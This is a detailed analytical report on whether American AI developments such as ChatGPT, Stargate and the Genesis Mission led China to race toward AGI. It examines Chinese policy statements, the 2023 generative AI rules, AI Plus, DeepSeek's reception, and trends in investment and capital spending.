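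Qian adds that many Chinese scientists think AI will need a body, or at least constant contact with the physical world, before it can match people. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, holds a version of this view. These scientists therefore expect a slower route to AGI, in which robots and factory data matter more than giant data centres. The view may appeal partly because China has plenty of factories and too few chips. The absence of a 100,000-chip cluster is weaker evidence of Chinese intentions if the people who want AGI don't think such a cluster would produce it.

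### What Benjamin Todd heard in China

The evidence that China could be provoked into racing is much thinner. Its best-known source is Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who spent two weeks in China and published *Why a US AI "Manhattan Project" Could Backfire* in 2024. Todd asked people there what might make China take AGI seriously. Most said they did not know. One suggestion was that a high-profile AI project led by the US government would do so fastest, especially if its declared aim was American dominance.

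Todd concluded that calls for an American Manhattan Project could easily backfire, and that Americans who wanted to keep their lead would do better to stay quiet and hope that nothing changed. If the United States went ahead with such a project anyway, Todd thought it would need much stricter export controls.

A two-week visit allows a few dozen conversations at most, mainly with people willing to discuss AGI with a foreigner. Few if any of them would have a say in whether China began a national project. They were guessing how their leaders would react to something that had not happened. The guess people now repeat was one suggestion among many admissions that they didn't know. It has some value because people who live and work in China know its politics better than most outsiders, but it can't support a confident forecast.

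Visitors also bring back different impressions. The physicist Steve Hsu, who visited that year too, heard "quiet confidence" that nothing the United States did could stop China's rise, and believed that government and industry were already planning together to stay at the frontier of AI. *Mandate of AI* recounts visits to almost every major Chinese laboratory in April 2026. Many researchers there were absorbed in the technology itself and did not seem to feel the responsibility for humanity's future that their counterparts in Silicon Valley often feel. That fits Todd's picture of a country not gripped by AGI, but a laboratory's staff can be more or less alarmed than the government.

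There are also reasons to expect provocation that don't depend on travelers' reports. A large American state project would suggest to Chinese leaders that the US government, which can question its own laboratories, believes AGI is within reach and means to use it against them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) connects this to the security dilemma, in which each state arms out of fear and so frightens the other. If the first country to build superintelligence might dominate the world, even a cautious government could feel it had to compete.

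But Rendall and colleagues point out that policymakers with no concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An announcement may not change their minds. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, expects the shock to come later, when an American company shows a working AGI in public. Xi would then realise his mistake and declare a national emergency, and China would catch up within a year or two. In Gwern's account American success provokes China, whereas in Todd's notes the attempt is enough to do so.

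China could also respond to a threat without racing. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, Eric Schmidt, the AI executive Alexandr Wang and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in March 2025 that an American bid for sole control of superintelligence could lead China to retaliate, perhaps with a cyberattack. Sabotage would be especially attractive to a country too short of chips to catch up.

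### Three American projects and the Chinese response

Since Todd's trip, people have compared three US developments to a Manhattan Project or treated them as a national push for AGI. None fully matches the trigger Todd described, which was a high-profile, state-led project aimed at dominance.

| Date | American step | Led by the state? | Aimed at AGI? | Nearest Chinese step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
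| November 2024 | A congressional commission recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" | Would have been | Yes | None apparent |
| January 2025 | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate | No, private money with White House support | Largely | Bank of China's AI programme, the same month |
| November 2025 | Trump orders the Genesis Mission | Yes | No, at science | The five-year plan of March 2026 |

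In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was already "racing towards AGI", though the commission's 793-page report offered no evidence for this. The recommendation's wording was highly provocative, but it was not binding.

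On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, at the White House. Later that month, the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI over five years. Its chairman called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security".

This was probably not a reply to Stargate, although it looks like one. Chinese officials could hardly have put together a five-year programme, and a launch attended by four government agencies and most of the big technology companies, in ten days. Only a small part of the money was for AGI research. The rest would go to chips, robots, drones, new materials and biological manufacturing, and the funding would include loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as investment. State banks dislike risk, as the Skeptic notes, and are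 unlikely to bet on a research breakthrough. But the Believer is right that the bank's chairman gave priority to computing centres, so some of the money may have supported large models.

Stargate's effect is also hard to isolate because DeepSeek released its R1 model the day before Stargate was announced. In the following weeks DeepSeek's founder met Premier Li Qiang and Xi, and Alibaba announced its $52.4 billion investment. In April the Politburo studied AI again. Stargate could have contributed to any of this, but the people who see a turning point in early 2025 generally credit DeepSeek. Johnson does, and so does ChinaTalk's Believer, who would have had good reason to cite Stargate. DeepSeek's success may have done more to raise AI's standing in Beijing than Stargate did, even though Stargate was the largest American investment plan yet announced.

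Trump's Genesis Mission is a government campaign to use AI in scientific research, centred on the national laboratories. Zhang Zhipeng dismissed it in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, a December 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post, writing that Washington was "standing in line like a customer" to buy technology it did not control. Amazon, for example, had pledged up to $50 billion for computing for the US government. Zhang was expressing a personal opinion, and other Chinese commentators may have taken the project more seriously. China's five-year plan came out four months after Trump's order, but the Party had settled its outline in October 2025, before the order. China's push for AI in science also predated the order, since the AI Plus plan had called for scientific foundation models in August 2025.

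Beijing does not appear to have answered any of the three with a comparable project. The Wire China essay, published ten months after the commission's report and eight months after Stargate, found none. Qian, writing after the 2026 plan, describes Chinese work on AGI as a movement of scientists and companies that is gradually gaining influence at the top, not as a Manhattan Project. China could be hiding a project, as the United States hid the Manhattan Project, but a programme on the scale of Stargate would be hard to keep secret because it would need so many chips and so much electricity.

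The record therefore counts against a strong form of the provocation claim, that aggressive talk or a large private investment is enough to make China race to AGI. It is little evidence for or against Todd's version, because the United States has not yet launched a well-funded state project with the declared aim of reaching AGI first.

### The picture in autumn 2026

In 2025, ChinaTalk suggested that if China changed course, the government or major investors would start to concentrate resources radically and change their public tone at the same time.

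The Chinese government's tone on AI has changed somewhat. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei (2026) counts 52 mentions of AI in the new five-year plan, about five times as many as in the previous one, and notes that computing power has its own chapter. He also says the American and Chinese governments both now believe that the country with the most powerful AI will come out ahead economically and militarily in the coming decades. If Chinese leaders do believe this, they already have one of the main reasons to race. But VandeHei concluded in September that they cared most about control and adoption, with a goal of integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030.

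Chinese officials had also begun to speak of AI as a threat. That month Chen Yixin, the head of China's main spy agency, publicly warned that others could use AI for "cognitive warfare against China" and endanger its political system. Chen worried that AI would turn people against the Party, which is a reason to control AI at home and only indirectly a reason to build AGI before the Americans.

There is less sign that the government has concentrated resources. The closest thing is the State Council's June call for very large computing clusters, which would serve AI Plus as well as a race to AGI. Beijing was also still letting companies give away their best models. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi again praised open source and described AI as a public good, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The heads of Chinese laboratories said the government had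 not pressed them to close their models, although there were already reports that it might restrict exports of the most advanced ones. In October the government proposed export limits on some AI technologies. A government that thought it was close to a decisive lead would probably go further and stop companies from giving away their best models, but openness also suits a country that is behind and wants foreign users.

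Rendall and colleagues still judged in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If China does start racing, its late start could make the race more dangerous. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Qian quotes, said in December 2025 that the later a country comes to a technology, the higher the cost. He added that "dangerous outcomes are very possible" if Chinese leaders come to believe in AGI. Qian doubts they would copy the American approach even then, and expects them to put much of the effort into robots and other machines that learn from the physical world.

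## Whether government policy changed, and why

On 13 February 2023, less than eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Beijing city government published an AI white paper that promised to help "leading enterprises in creating large models comparable to ChatGPT", in Irene Zhang's translation. The city had also opened 15,880 public datasets to AI companies as training material. On 22 February, Nikkei Asia reported that the authorities had told Tencent and the payments company Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, even through other companies' apps. Apple later had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store, according to *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang.

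Officials wanted a Chinese ChatGPT whose answers they could control, and keeping the American one out also protected the companies trying to build it. The two steps make little sense without ChatGPT, but both required little of the government. The white paper covered the city's whole AI industry, so officials had probably been preparing it for some time and added the line about ChatGPT late. The order to Tencent and Ant cost the state nothing. The only evidence for it is one newspaper's report.

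In 2023, China's leaders changed what they said about AI, and the government changed what it required of companies and what it paid for. These changes came at different times and for different reasons.

### The Politburo's sentence on general AI

Every December, China's leaders hold a conference to set economic priorities for the coming year. In 2022 they met about two weeks after ChatGPT's release and made AI development one of the priorities, according to *China just gave the world a blueprint for reining in generative A.I.* (Confino, 2023). They had very little time to react to ChatGPT, and AI had been a national priority since 2017, so the conference probably just confirmed existing policy.

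The Politburo's statement of 28 April 2023 is more plausibly a response to American advances. The leaders said that "importance must be attached to the development of artificial general intelligence", and in the same sentence called for a good environment for innovation and high alert against risks. But China Daily's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023) shows that AI was a small part of the meeting, which was about the economy. The leaders came to AI after electric cars, charging points, energy storage and power grids.

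In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, Heide still sees a policy shift, because earlier national documents had rarely mentioned general systems. Heide also found an official definition of the disputed Chinese term. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, quoted the Politburo and defined general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition describes a system more independent than the ChatGPT of 2023, but does not require it to match human abilities.

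About a week after the Politburo meeting, Xi urged China to seize the opportunities of AI in building a modern industrial system. Pan noted in *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence* that Xi had now stressed AI twice in less than a fortnight. On 30 May, Xi led a Party meeting on national security that called for better "security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence", according to AP's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023). China's leaders were paying more attention to AI than the year before, both as a source of growth and as a danger.

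The Beijing city government turned the Politburo's sentence into a programme within weeks. Its main concern was computing power, which it called an "urgent" need. It planned to pool and subsidise computing from Alibaba's cloud business and a city supercomputing centre, give large-model developers priority, and borrow capacity from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. It also set up a nine-member partnership to supply training data, and planned to fund research on reasoning and on making models follow human intentions.

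Beijing put money into the new programme through computing subsidies. ChatGPT had given the city a reason to support large models, and Heide thinks the American chip controls had made computing harder to get. However, the city had been backing general AI since 2020, so the programme added large models to an existing commitment.

### What changed between the draft rules and the final ones

The CAC reacted to ChatGPT by trying to control it. On 11 April 2023 it published draft rules for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code. The final rules came out on 13 July and took effect on 15 August. The main differences between the draft and final rules, given below, are based on the translations in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative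 Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | July rules |
|---|---|---|
| Issued by | The CAC | The CAC and six other agencies |
| AI not offered to the public | No exemption | Exempt |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider must take effective measures to increase them |
| Answers | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
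| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden answers | Retrain or otherwise fix the model within three months | Stop them, correct the model and tell the authorities; no deadline |
| Users' real names | Required | Clause removed |
| Profiling of users | Banned | Ban removed |
| Addiction and over-reliance | Protect all users | Protect minors |
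| Misuse by users | Suspend or end service, even for unethical business conduct | Warn, restrict or suspend, for illegal acts |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | None where no other law applies |
| Foreign services | No separate clause | CAC can have them blocked if they break Chinese rules |

The changes on accuracy probably helped companies most. Language models sometimes state falsehoods, and nobody can check all the internet text they learn from, so even a careful company could have broken the draft rules. The final rules require companies to take proper care, a standard Angela Zhang likens to negligence. Removing the three-month deadline also spared companies from retraining expensive models at short notice.

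Other concessions were smaller than they look. The final rules dropped the draft's real-name clause, but the duty it referred to remained in force under the Cybersecurity Law. The dropped fines were trivial for a company like Baidu, and providers can still face penalties under other laws. The draft's Chinese wording can also be read as covering research only when it leads to a public service, in which case the research exemption clarified the rules more than it loosened them. The narrower security assessment still applies to a popular chatbot, because such a chatbot can easily sway public opinion.

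The Party also kept the control it cared about most. Chatbots must still uphold "Core Socialist Values", and providers are still responsible for what their models produce. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, think inspections even became stricter, because companies must now give inspectors data and technical help, whereas under the draft they only had to provide descriptions.

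The final rules also contain a good deal of industrial policy. The agencies promised "tolerant and cautious" regulation and encouraged companies to share computing resources and public data. The draft does not mention chips, but Article 6 of the final rules encourages both innovation in chips and the use of "safe and reliable" ones. The American export controls explain that addition better than ChatGPT does.

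### Who wanted softer rules

Chinese scholars had held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes to the draft, and large technology companies, particularly Baidu, had quietly lobbied for similar ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie's evidence for the lobbying is thin, because the only source it cites there is a newspaper article about Ernie Bot's launch in March, before the draft existed.

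Sun and Zeng name more of the companies whose comments appear to have influenced the text: Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk. They also mention research institutes tied to the industry ministry. SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, which had made their names in facial recognition, were now trying to influence the rules for a newer kind of AI. Sun and Zeng rely partly on public statements about the draft, which show what these companies wanted but not whose argument persuaded the CAC.

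Other agencies wanted changes too. Angela Zhang describes the final text as a compromise after intense negotiations between the CAC, which is mainly concerned with information and security, and ministries that wanted AI to grow. The NDRC, the economic planner, signed second, after the CAC. Carnegie notes that the order of signatures is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy.

The dates give a better idea of which factor was decisive. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, point out that the final rules appeared one day after Premier Li Qiang met internet companies and encouraged them. But Sun and Zeng report that the CAC had approved its final version on 23 May, seven weeks before that meeting. Unless the other agencies rewrote it afterwards, the changes were made in the six weeks after the draft came out.

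No American release in those six weeks was comparable to ChatGPT or GPT-4. But the Politburo asked for a good environment for innovation 17 days after the CAC published its draft. That instruction and the complaints are the most likely reasons for the softer text.

ChatGPT affected the rules indirectly. The CAC had known about ChatGPT for more than four months when it published its strict draft, so knowing about an American lead was not enough to make the regulator lenient. It became lenient only under pressure from political leaders, economic ministries and companies, some of whom were also worried about the economy.

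### Carnegie's policy cycles

The Carnegie Endowment sees the softer rules as part of a longer cycle, in which Chinese leaders loosen control and use AI to promote growth when they think their technology is behind, then tighten control again when they feel strong. It divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5 per cent a year | Subsidies and few rules |
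| 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in important areas | Growth of 2.3 per cent in 2020, 8.4 per cent in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, new rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind | Growth of 3.1 per cent in 2022, then a weak recovery | Softer rules, larger role for the NDRC |
| Since early 2025 | Close to the best | Weak | Wider use of AI, with some new controls |

The third period is a poor test of the theory because ChatGPT arrived during an economic slump. Property developers were in trouble, and in late 2022 people protested in the streets against Covid lockdowns. By June 2023 official youth unemployment was 21.3 per cent. These problems gave the government good reason to go easier on technology companies even if it had thought Chinese AI was the best in the world. The softer rules could therefore have been a response to the weak economy, to a sense of weakness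 in AI, or to both.

Policy in other fields suggests that the slump mattered a great deal. In September 2023, after complaints from companies and investors, the CAC proposed to drop security assessments for most transfers of business data abroad, which ChatGPT cannot explain. Angela Zhang sees the AI rules as part of an effort to restore business confidence after a regulatory crackdown that had cut the value of Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion. She also thinks the American chip controls made Beijing less willing to burden its own AI industry.

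But ChatGPT better explains why the government chose general AI, since a slump is no particular reason to favor it over other industries. Without ChatGPT, Beijing would probably still have eased its treatment of internet companies in 2023, but the Politburo might not have mentioned general AI, and the CAC would have had much less reason to write chatbot rules that year.

The earlier periods give the theory only modest support. From 2017 to 2020 the economy was growing steadily and the rules were loose, which fits the idea that leaders relax control when they feel behind. But they may also have had little to regulate, since recommendation algorithms and deepfakes were only starting to worry them. The crackdown that followed also hit private tutoring and ride-hailing, so Xi's wider campaign against private wealth and power explains much more of it than confidence in facial recognition software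 does.

Carnegie's fourth period is the most useful for telling the two causes apart, because it is the first in which they should have opposite effects. DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese leaders more confident, which should lead to tighter control, while the economy remained weak, which should keep control loose.

The government did tighten its control over people who work in AI. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, began screening investors before they could meet the company's managers, and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Authorities also told leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States. These measures are meant to keep a valuable company from losing secrets and staff, not to make chatbots more obedient.

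There is less evidence that the government tightened regulation of AI products. It issued new rules in March 2025 on labelling AI-generated content, but the deepfake rules of January 2023 already required some labels. The CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. The 2023 figure covers only about four and a half months, so the monthly rate rose by roughly 40 per cent. China also put off a general AI law. The State Council had announced plans in June 2023 to draft one, according to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*.

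The economic motive seems to have prevailed in policy on AI products, while greater confidence led the government to tighten control over the people who make them. Carnegie was right that the new period would be hard to predict, but its idea that confident leaders tighten control explains only the policy toward people.

Carnegie also suggests that regulators may have relaxed their treatment of chatbots partly because they found the technology less dangerous than they had feared. A chatbot gives each answer to one person, so a forbidden remark about Taiwan does less damage than a social media post that reaches millions. The CAC had also become better at testing models for political obedience.

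The government eased the burden on companies in 2023, but its leaders kept warning about risks and calling for control. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years, called for a system to supervise AI safety.

### The first appearance of AI Plus

Premier Li Qiang announced the AI Plus campaign on 5 March 2024 in the Government Work Report, which the premier presents to the national legislature every spring. Carnegie dates the campaign to the leaders' economic conference of December 2024, but the leaders were repeating the March announcement there.

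AI Plus appears to redirect an older government campaign, Internet Plus, launched in 2015, partly because of language models such as ChatGPT. Asia Society reports that after language models proved useful for many tasks, industry experts began to talk of moving from "+AI", in which AI helps with one job, to "AI+", in which a business organises its work around AI.

The events just before each later step make it easier to see whether Beijing was reacting to American progress or to China's own.

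| Policy step | American event shortly before | Chinese event shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus announced, 5 March 2024 | OpenAI shows Sora, a video generator, on 15 February | No comparable success |
| Xi meets technology founders, 17 February 2025 | Stargate, 21 January | DeepSeek's R1, 20 January |
| Politburo session on AI, 25 April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip, April; OpenAI's o3, 16 April | R1, three months earlier |
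| AI Plus directive, August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5, 7 August | Moonshot's K2, July |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Zhipu's share listing, January 2026 |

American companies release new models so often that almost any Chinese decision will follow one within a few weeks. A short gap between the two is therefore weak evidence of a reaction, especially when the decision takes months to prepare. For example, OpenAI announced Sora less than three weeks before the premier read the work report, but officials start drafting the report long before he reads it.

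### The welcome for DeepSeek

The government's embrace of AI founders in early 2025 is the policy change with the clearest trigger, DeepSeek's release of R1. Four weeks after the release, Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's founder and Jack Ma of Alibaba. Ma's presence showed how far official attitudes had changed, because regulators had stopped the share listing of his Ant Group in 2020. The weak economy gave the government a reason to court private business in general, but it does not explain why the meeting included DeepSeek's founder, who had been little known outside the industry a few months earlier.

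Local governments and state-owned companies then hurried to use DeepSeek's models. Doctors consulted them on treatment plans, and officials used them in searches for missing people. Carnegie compares this to the rush after the 2017 plan, when the same bodies bought AI products to show they were carrying out the leadership's wishes. Some of the new users surely found the models helpful, but adopting them to please superiors is weak evidence of a stronger national effort.

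DeepSeek's R1 set off this official enthusiasm, but DeepSeek had built it in response to OpenAI's o1. Chinese leaders were impressed partly because R1 came close to the best American models. Without visible American models for comparison, they would have learned much less from R1 about where China stood.

### The Politburo session and the AI Plus directive

At the April 2025 Politburo session, three months after R1's release, Xi praised a "comprehensive and systematic leap" in China's AI strength. He also told the leaders to "face disparities head-on" and redouble their efforts, and named advanced chips and basic software as technologies that China still had to master, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Carnegie treats the session as a sign of renewed confidence, but the leaders apparently felt strong in models and weak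 in hardware, and Carnegie's single scale from behind to strong cannot show both.

The new licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 may have made Xi's remarks on chips more urgent, although China's leaders had been calling for self-reliance in core technology since at least 2018. OpenAI's o3 is a less likely influence. It came out nine days before the session, and Xi did not mention any foreign model in the remarks Xinhua reported.

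Xi asked officials to use taxation, public spending, government procurement and intellectual property policy to support AI. He also wanted AI taught at every stage of education, and better systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. On the same day, at a separate meeting on the economy, the Politburo called for faster progress on AI Plus and for a new section of the bond market for technology companies, Xinhua reported. As in 2023, the leaders turned to AI during economic trouble, and they said at the meeting that external shocks were having a growing effect.

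AI Plus was little more than a slogan until the State Council issued a directive on it in August 2025. Carnegie called it "a policy meme" in mid-2025 because it let officials claim resources for AI without specifying which ministry had to do what. The directive added some detail. Johnson describes plans for science, industry, consumption, public administration and international cooperation, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The government wanted companies that build their operations around AI from the start, and it wanted officials to use AI agents in their work.

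GPT-5 came out two weeks before the State Council issued the directive, far too late to have prompted it. The April call to speed up AI Plus is a better explanation. DeepSeek may have had some influence, since good, free Chinese models made it more realistic to ask hospitals and factories across the country to adopt AI. A province could adapt one for a fraction of the cost of training its own.

### The five-year plan's familiar target

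The plan for 2026–30 calls for breakthroughs in core AI technology and the full implementation of AI Plus. Beijing writes these plans on a fixed schedule, so the timing is not evidence of foreign influence. The new plan gives AI far more space than the previous one did, which suggests that AI had become a higher priority since 2021. That change followed both ChatGPT and R1, and the text alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

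China's main target for the size of its AI industry has hardly changed, however. The country is aiming for AI-related industries worth more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI reality goes beyond market volatility* (2026). The State Council set the same figure and deadline in its 2017 plan, before GPT-3 or ChatGPT existed. By 2025 the core AI industry had already reached 1.2 trillion yuan, above the 1 trillion that the plan had set for 2030. That could have justified raising the target for AI-related industries, unless officials now count the industry differently. Keeping the target makes sense if American advances changed which kinds of AI the government supported more than how large an industry it wanted.

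## Whether money, computing power and output rose beyond the earlier trend

China kept its 2017 target for the size of its AI industry, but investors and companies can spend more without a new target. If ChatGPT intensified China's AI effort, total spending should have risen above its earlier trend. But private investment in AI fell by about 44 per cent in China in 2023, while it rose by 22 per cent in the United States. The largest Chinese technology companies later raised their own spending to far more than start-ups received in 2023.

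### The main figures

The best-known investment series comes from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The data company Quid supplies the figures, which cover private investment in AI start-ups that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They exclude listed companies, companies' own research and capital spending, and public money, as Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) explains. The series therefore omits Alibaba's spending on chips, for example.

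The table shows this series with two counts of output: "notable" AI models, which the research group Epoch AI selects, and the generative AI services that companies registered with the CAC. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Year | Private AI investment, China ($bn) | United States ($bn) | Europe ($bn) | Notable models, China | Notable models, US | Services registered with the CAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
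| 2013–20, yearly average | about 7 | about 16 | – | – | – | No system |
| 2021 | about 24 | about 85 | – | – | – | No system |
| 2022 | 13.9 | 55.1 | 12.8 | – | – | No system |
| 2023 | 7.8 | 67.2 | 11.0 | 15 | 61 | 64 |
| 2024 | 9.3 | 109.1 | 19.4 | 15 | 40 | 238 |
| 2025 | 12.4 | 285.9 | 20.9 | 30 | 50 | – |

The investment figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) and *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Those for 2022 are calculated from the percentage changes in the 2024 report. Figures for earlier years are rougher because they also depend on the 2022 declines that Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade* (2023) took from an older edition of the index. "Europe" means the European Union and Britain up to 2023 and the whole continent after that.

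CSET keeps a separate series that also counts mergers and acquisitions. Buyers and sellers do not disclose the price in about 40 per cent of its deals, so CSET estimates those prices from similar deals, according to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026). Such choices can change the totals considerably. For 2024, MERICS estimated that Chinese AI companies raised $7.3 billion, $2 billion less than Quid did.

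### The fall in 2023

The size of the 2023 fall is uncertain because Quid keeps adding companies to its database, which changes old totals. Stanford's 2025 report implies that Chinese start-ups raised $9.5 billion in 2023, not $7.8 billion. It also implies that they raised $4.7 billion more between 2013 and 2022 than earlier data showed. Investment still fell in 2023, by 32 per cent if none of that extra money was raised in 2022 and by 49 per cent if all of it was.

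AI investment was already falling before ChatGPT could have had any effect. In 2022 it dropped by 41 per cent in China and 36 per cent in the United States, after a worldwide boom in 2021. The two countries' trends diverged only in 2023, when American investors put $18.2 billion into the category that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, while Chinese start-ups in that category raised about $30 million. Without that category, the American total would have been $49 billion, less than in 2022. Much of the American increase therefore went to a handful of companies that had no Chinese equivalent of the same size.

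The fall in total private investment that year is evidence against the broad version of the surge view, in which ChatGPT led Chinese investors to put more money into AI as a whole. It is weaker evidence against the narrow version, in which they put more into language models, because Moonshot, Baichuan and 01.AI raised large sums while investors cut back elsewhere. In the report's terms, private investors redirected their money rather than intensifying their effort.

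Quid's own figures for generative AI fit this only loosely. They put Chinese investment at $0.65 billion in 2023, $2.11 billion in 2024 and $1.48 billion in 2025, or 8, 23 and 12 per cent of the totals first published for those years. But the 2023 figure is almost certainly too low. Moonshot's two rounds and Baichuan's two add up to about $0.63 billion, which would leave almost nothing for Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. One deal, Alibaba's $1 billion investment in Moonshot, may account for nearly half of the 2024 figure. Still, missing deals are unlikely to make the broad version true, because they would have to be worth more than $6 billion to offset the fall in the total.

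Defenders of the surge view can reply that investment would have fallen even further without ChatGPT. This is quite possible, because higher interest rates, the property slump and the loss of American investors all reduced the money available. The departure of American investors probably explains little of the fall in 2023, however. They put only $1.3 billion of venture capital into all Chinese industries in 2022, according to MERICS, so their complete withdrawal could account for at most about a fifth of the drop in AI investment.

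Venture funding in China also reportedly halved in early 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. If Chinese investors responded quickly to impressive AI, that should have been one of their best quarters. Yet Quid's total for Chinese AI rose by 32 per cent for the year. If AI funding did halve for one quarter, funding in the other three must have been about 60 per cent higher than a year earlier. Investors may have needed several months to find companies and agree on terms, or the halving may have been mostly in other industries. Either way, one quarter is too short a period for judging a response.

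### Testing for a departure from trend

A test of whether China's efforts intensified starts by extending the earlier trend and measuring how far the actual figure departs from it. Because interest rates and stock markets affect investment everywhere, the test should also measure how far other countries that saw the same American advance departed from their own trends.

Private investment in China fell by 41.3 per cent in 2022, to $13.91 billion. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would have been $8.2 billion in 2023. The actual figure was $7.8 billion, 5 per cent lower. If US investment had kept changing at its 2022 rate, it would have been $35.5 billion in 2023, and the actual figure was 89 per cent higher. Investment in ChatGPT's first full year was therefore far above trend in the United States but close to trend in China.

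A one-year trend is unreliable, especially when that year followed a boom, but a longer comparison gives much the same result for China. Chinese start-ups raised about $7 billion a year on average from 2013 to 2020, so 2023 was an ordinary year by the standards of the previous decade.

For the comparison with other countries, the United States is a bad choice, because OpenAI and its rivals are American and the advance itself drew money there. Europe is better. Europeans saw ChatGPT when the Chinese did, and had no OpenAI either. If Chinese investment had changed in the same proportion as European investment, it would have been

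13.91 × (11.00 / 12.81) = $11.94 billion.

The actual figure fell short by $4.18 billion, or 35 per cent. With the revised figures, the shortfall is between 21 and 41 per cent.

The calculation shows that any boost from ChatGPT was too weak to make up for everything else that was going wrong in China. It does not show that ChatGPT reduced investment there, because it combines ChatGPT's effect with those of China's property slump and recent crackdown on technology companies, neither of which Europe had.

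The result can also depend on the starting year. From 2024 to 2025, Chinese investment grew by 32 per cent and European investment by 7 per cent, so Chinese start-ups raised about 23 per cent more than they would have at Europe's pace. Measured from 2023 to 2025, they raised about 24 per cent less. The increase from 2024 looks like a reaction to R1, but 2024 was an exceptional year for Europe, with growth of 60 per cent that was unlikely to be repeated.

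Even with better data, the test also could not show what China would have done if OpenAI had kept its advances private. Every country saw the same American progress, so comparing countries can show only whether China reacted more or less strongly than others, such as Europe.

### Money from the state

Chinese governments invest mainly through "guidance funds", which officials set up to earn a return and serve the state's priorities. Stanford HAI's 2026 report cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion in companies between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI firms. Quid's total for private investment in Chinese AI from 2013 to 2023 is $104 billion. State money, which Quid's total excludes, could therefore make up the larger share of investment in Chinese AI.

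The estimate is a single sum for 24 years, so it can't show whether state investment in AI rose, fell or stayed level after November 2022. If the funds made up for the private money that disappeared in 2023, total investment may not have fallen. But it may also have fallen by more than the drop in private investment, since local governments were losing income from land sales during the property slump.

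On 6 March 2025, the government promised a $138 billion state venture capital fund for AI and other advanced technologies. That is more than all the private investment Quid has recorded in Chinese AI since 2013. The announcement came less than seven weeks after R1's release, which was probably too little time for officials to have designed such a fund from scratch. Nobody can yet say how much of the money will reach AI companies, or when, so adding the whole fund to 2025 spending would badly exaggerate the increase.

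### Capital spending by the large companies

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu report their capital spending every quarter. ByteDance is private and does not have to, so outsiders depend on leaks for its spending. The figures cover buildings and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, but the recent increases are mostly for AI.

| Company | Period | Billion yuan | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | July–September 2025 | 13.0 | 17.1 |
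| Tencent | January–March 2026 | 31.9 | 27.5 |
| Tencent | April–June 2026 | 59.3 | about 19 |
| Alibaba | April–June 2026 | 67.8 | – |
| Alibaba | July–September 2026 | 50.5 | 31.5 |
| Baidu | April–June 2026 | 11.4 | about 4 |
| ByteDance | Plan for all of 2026 | 160 | – |

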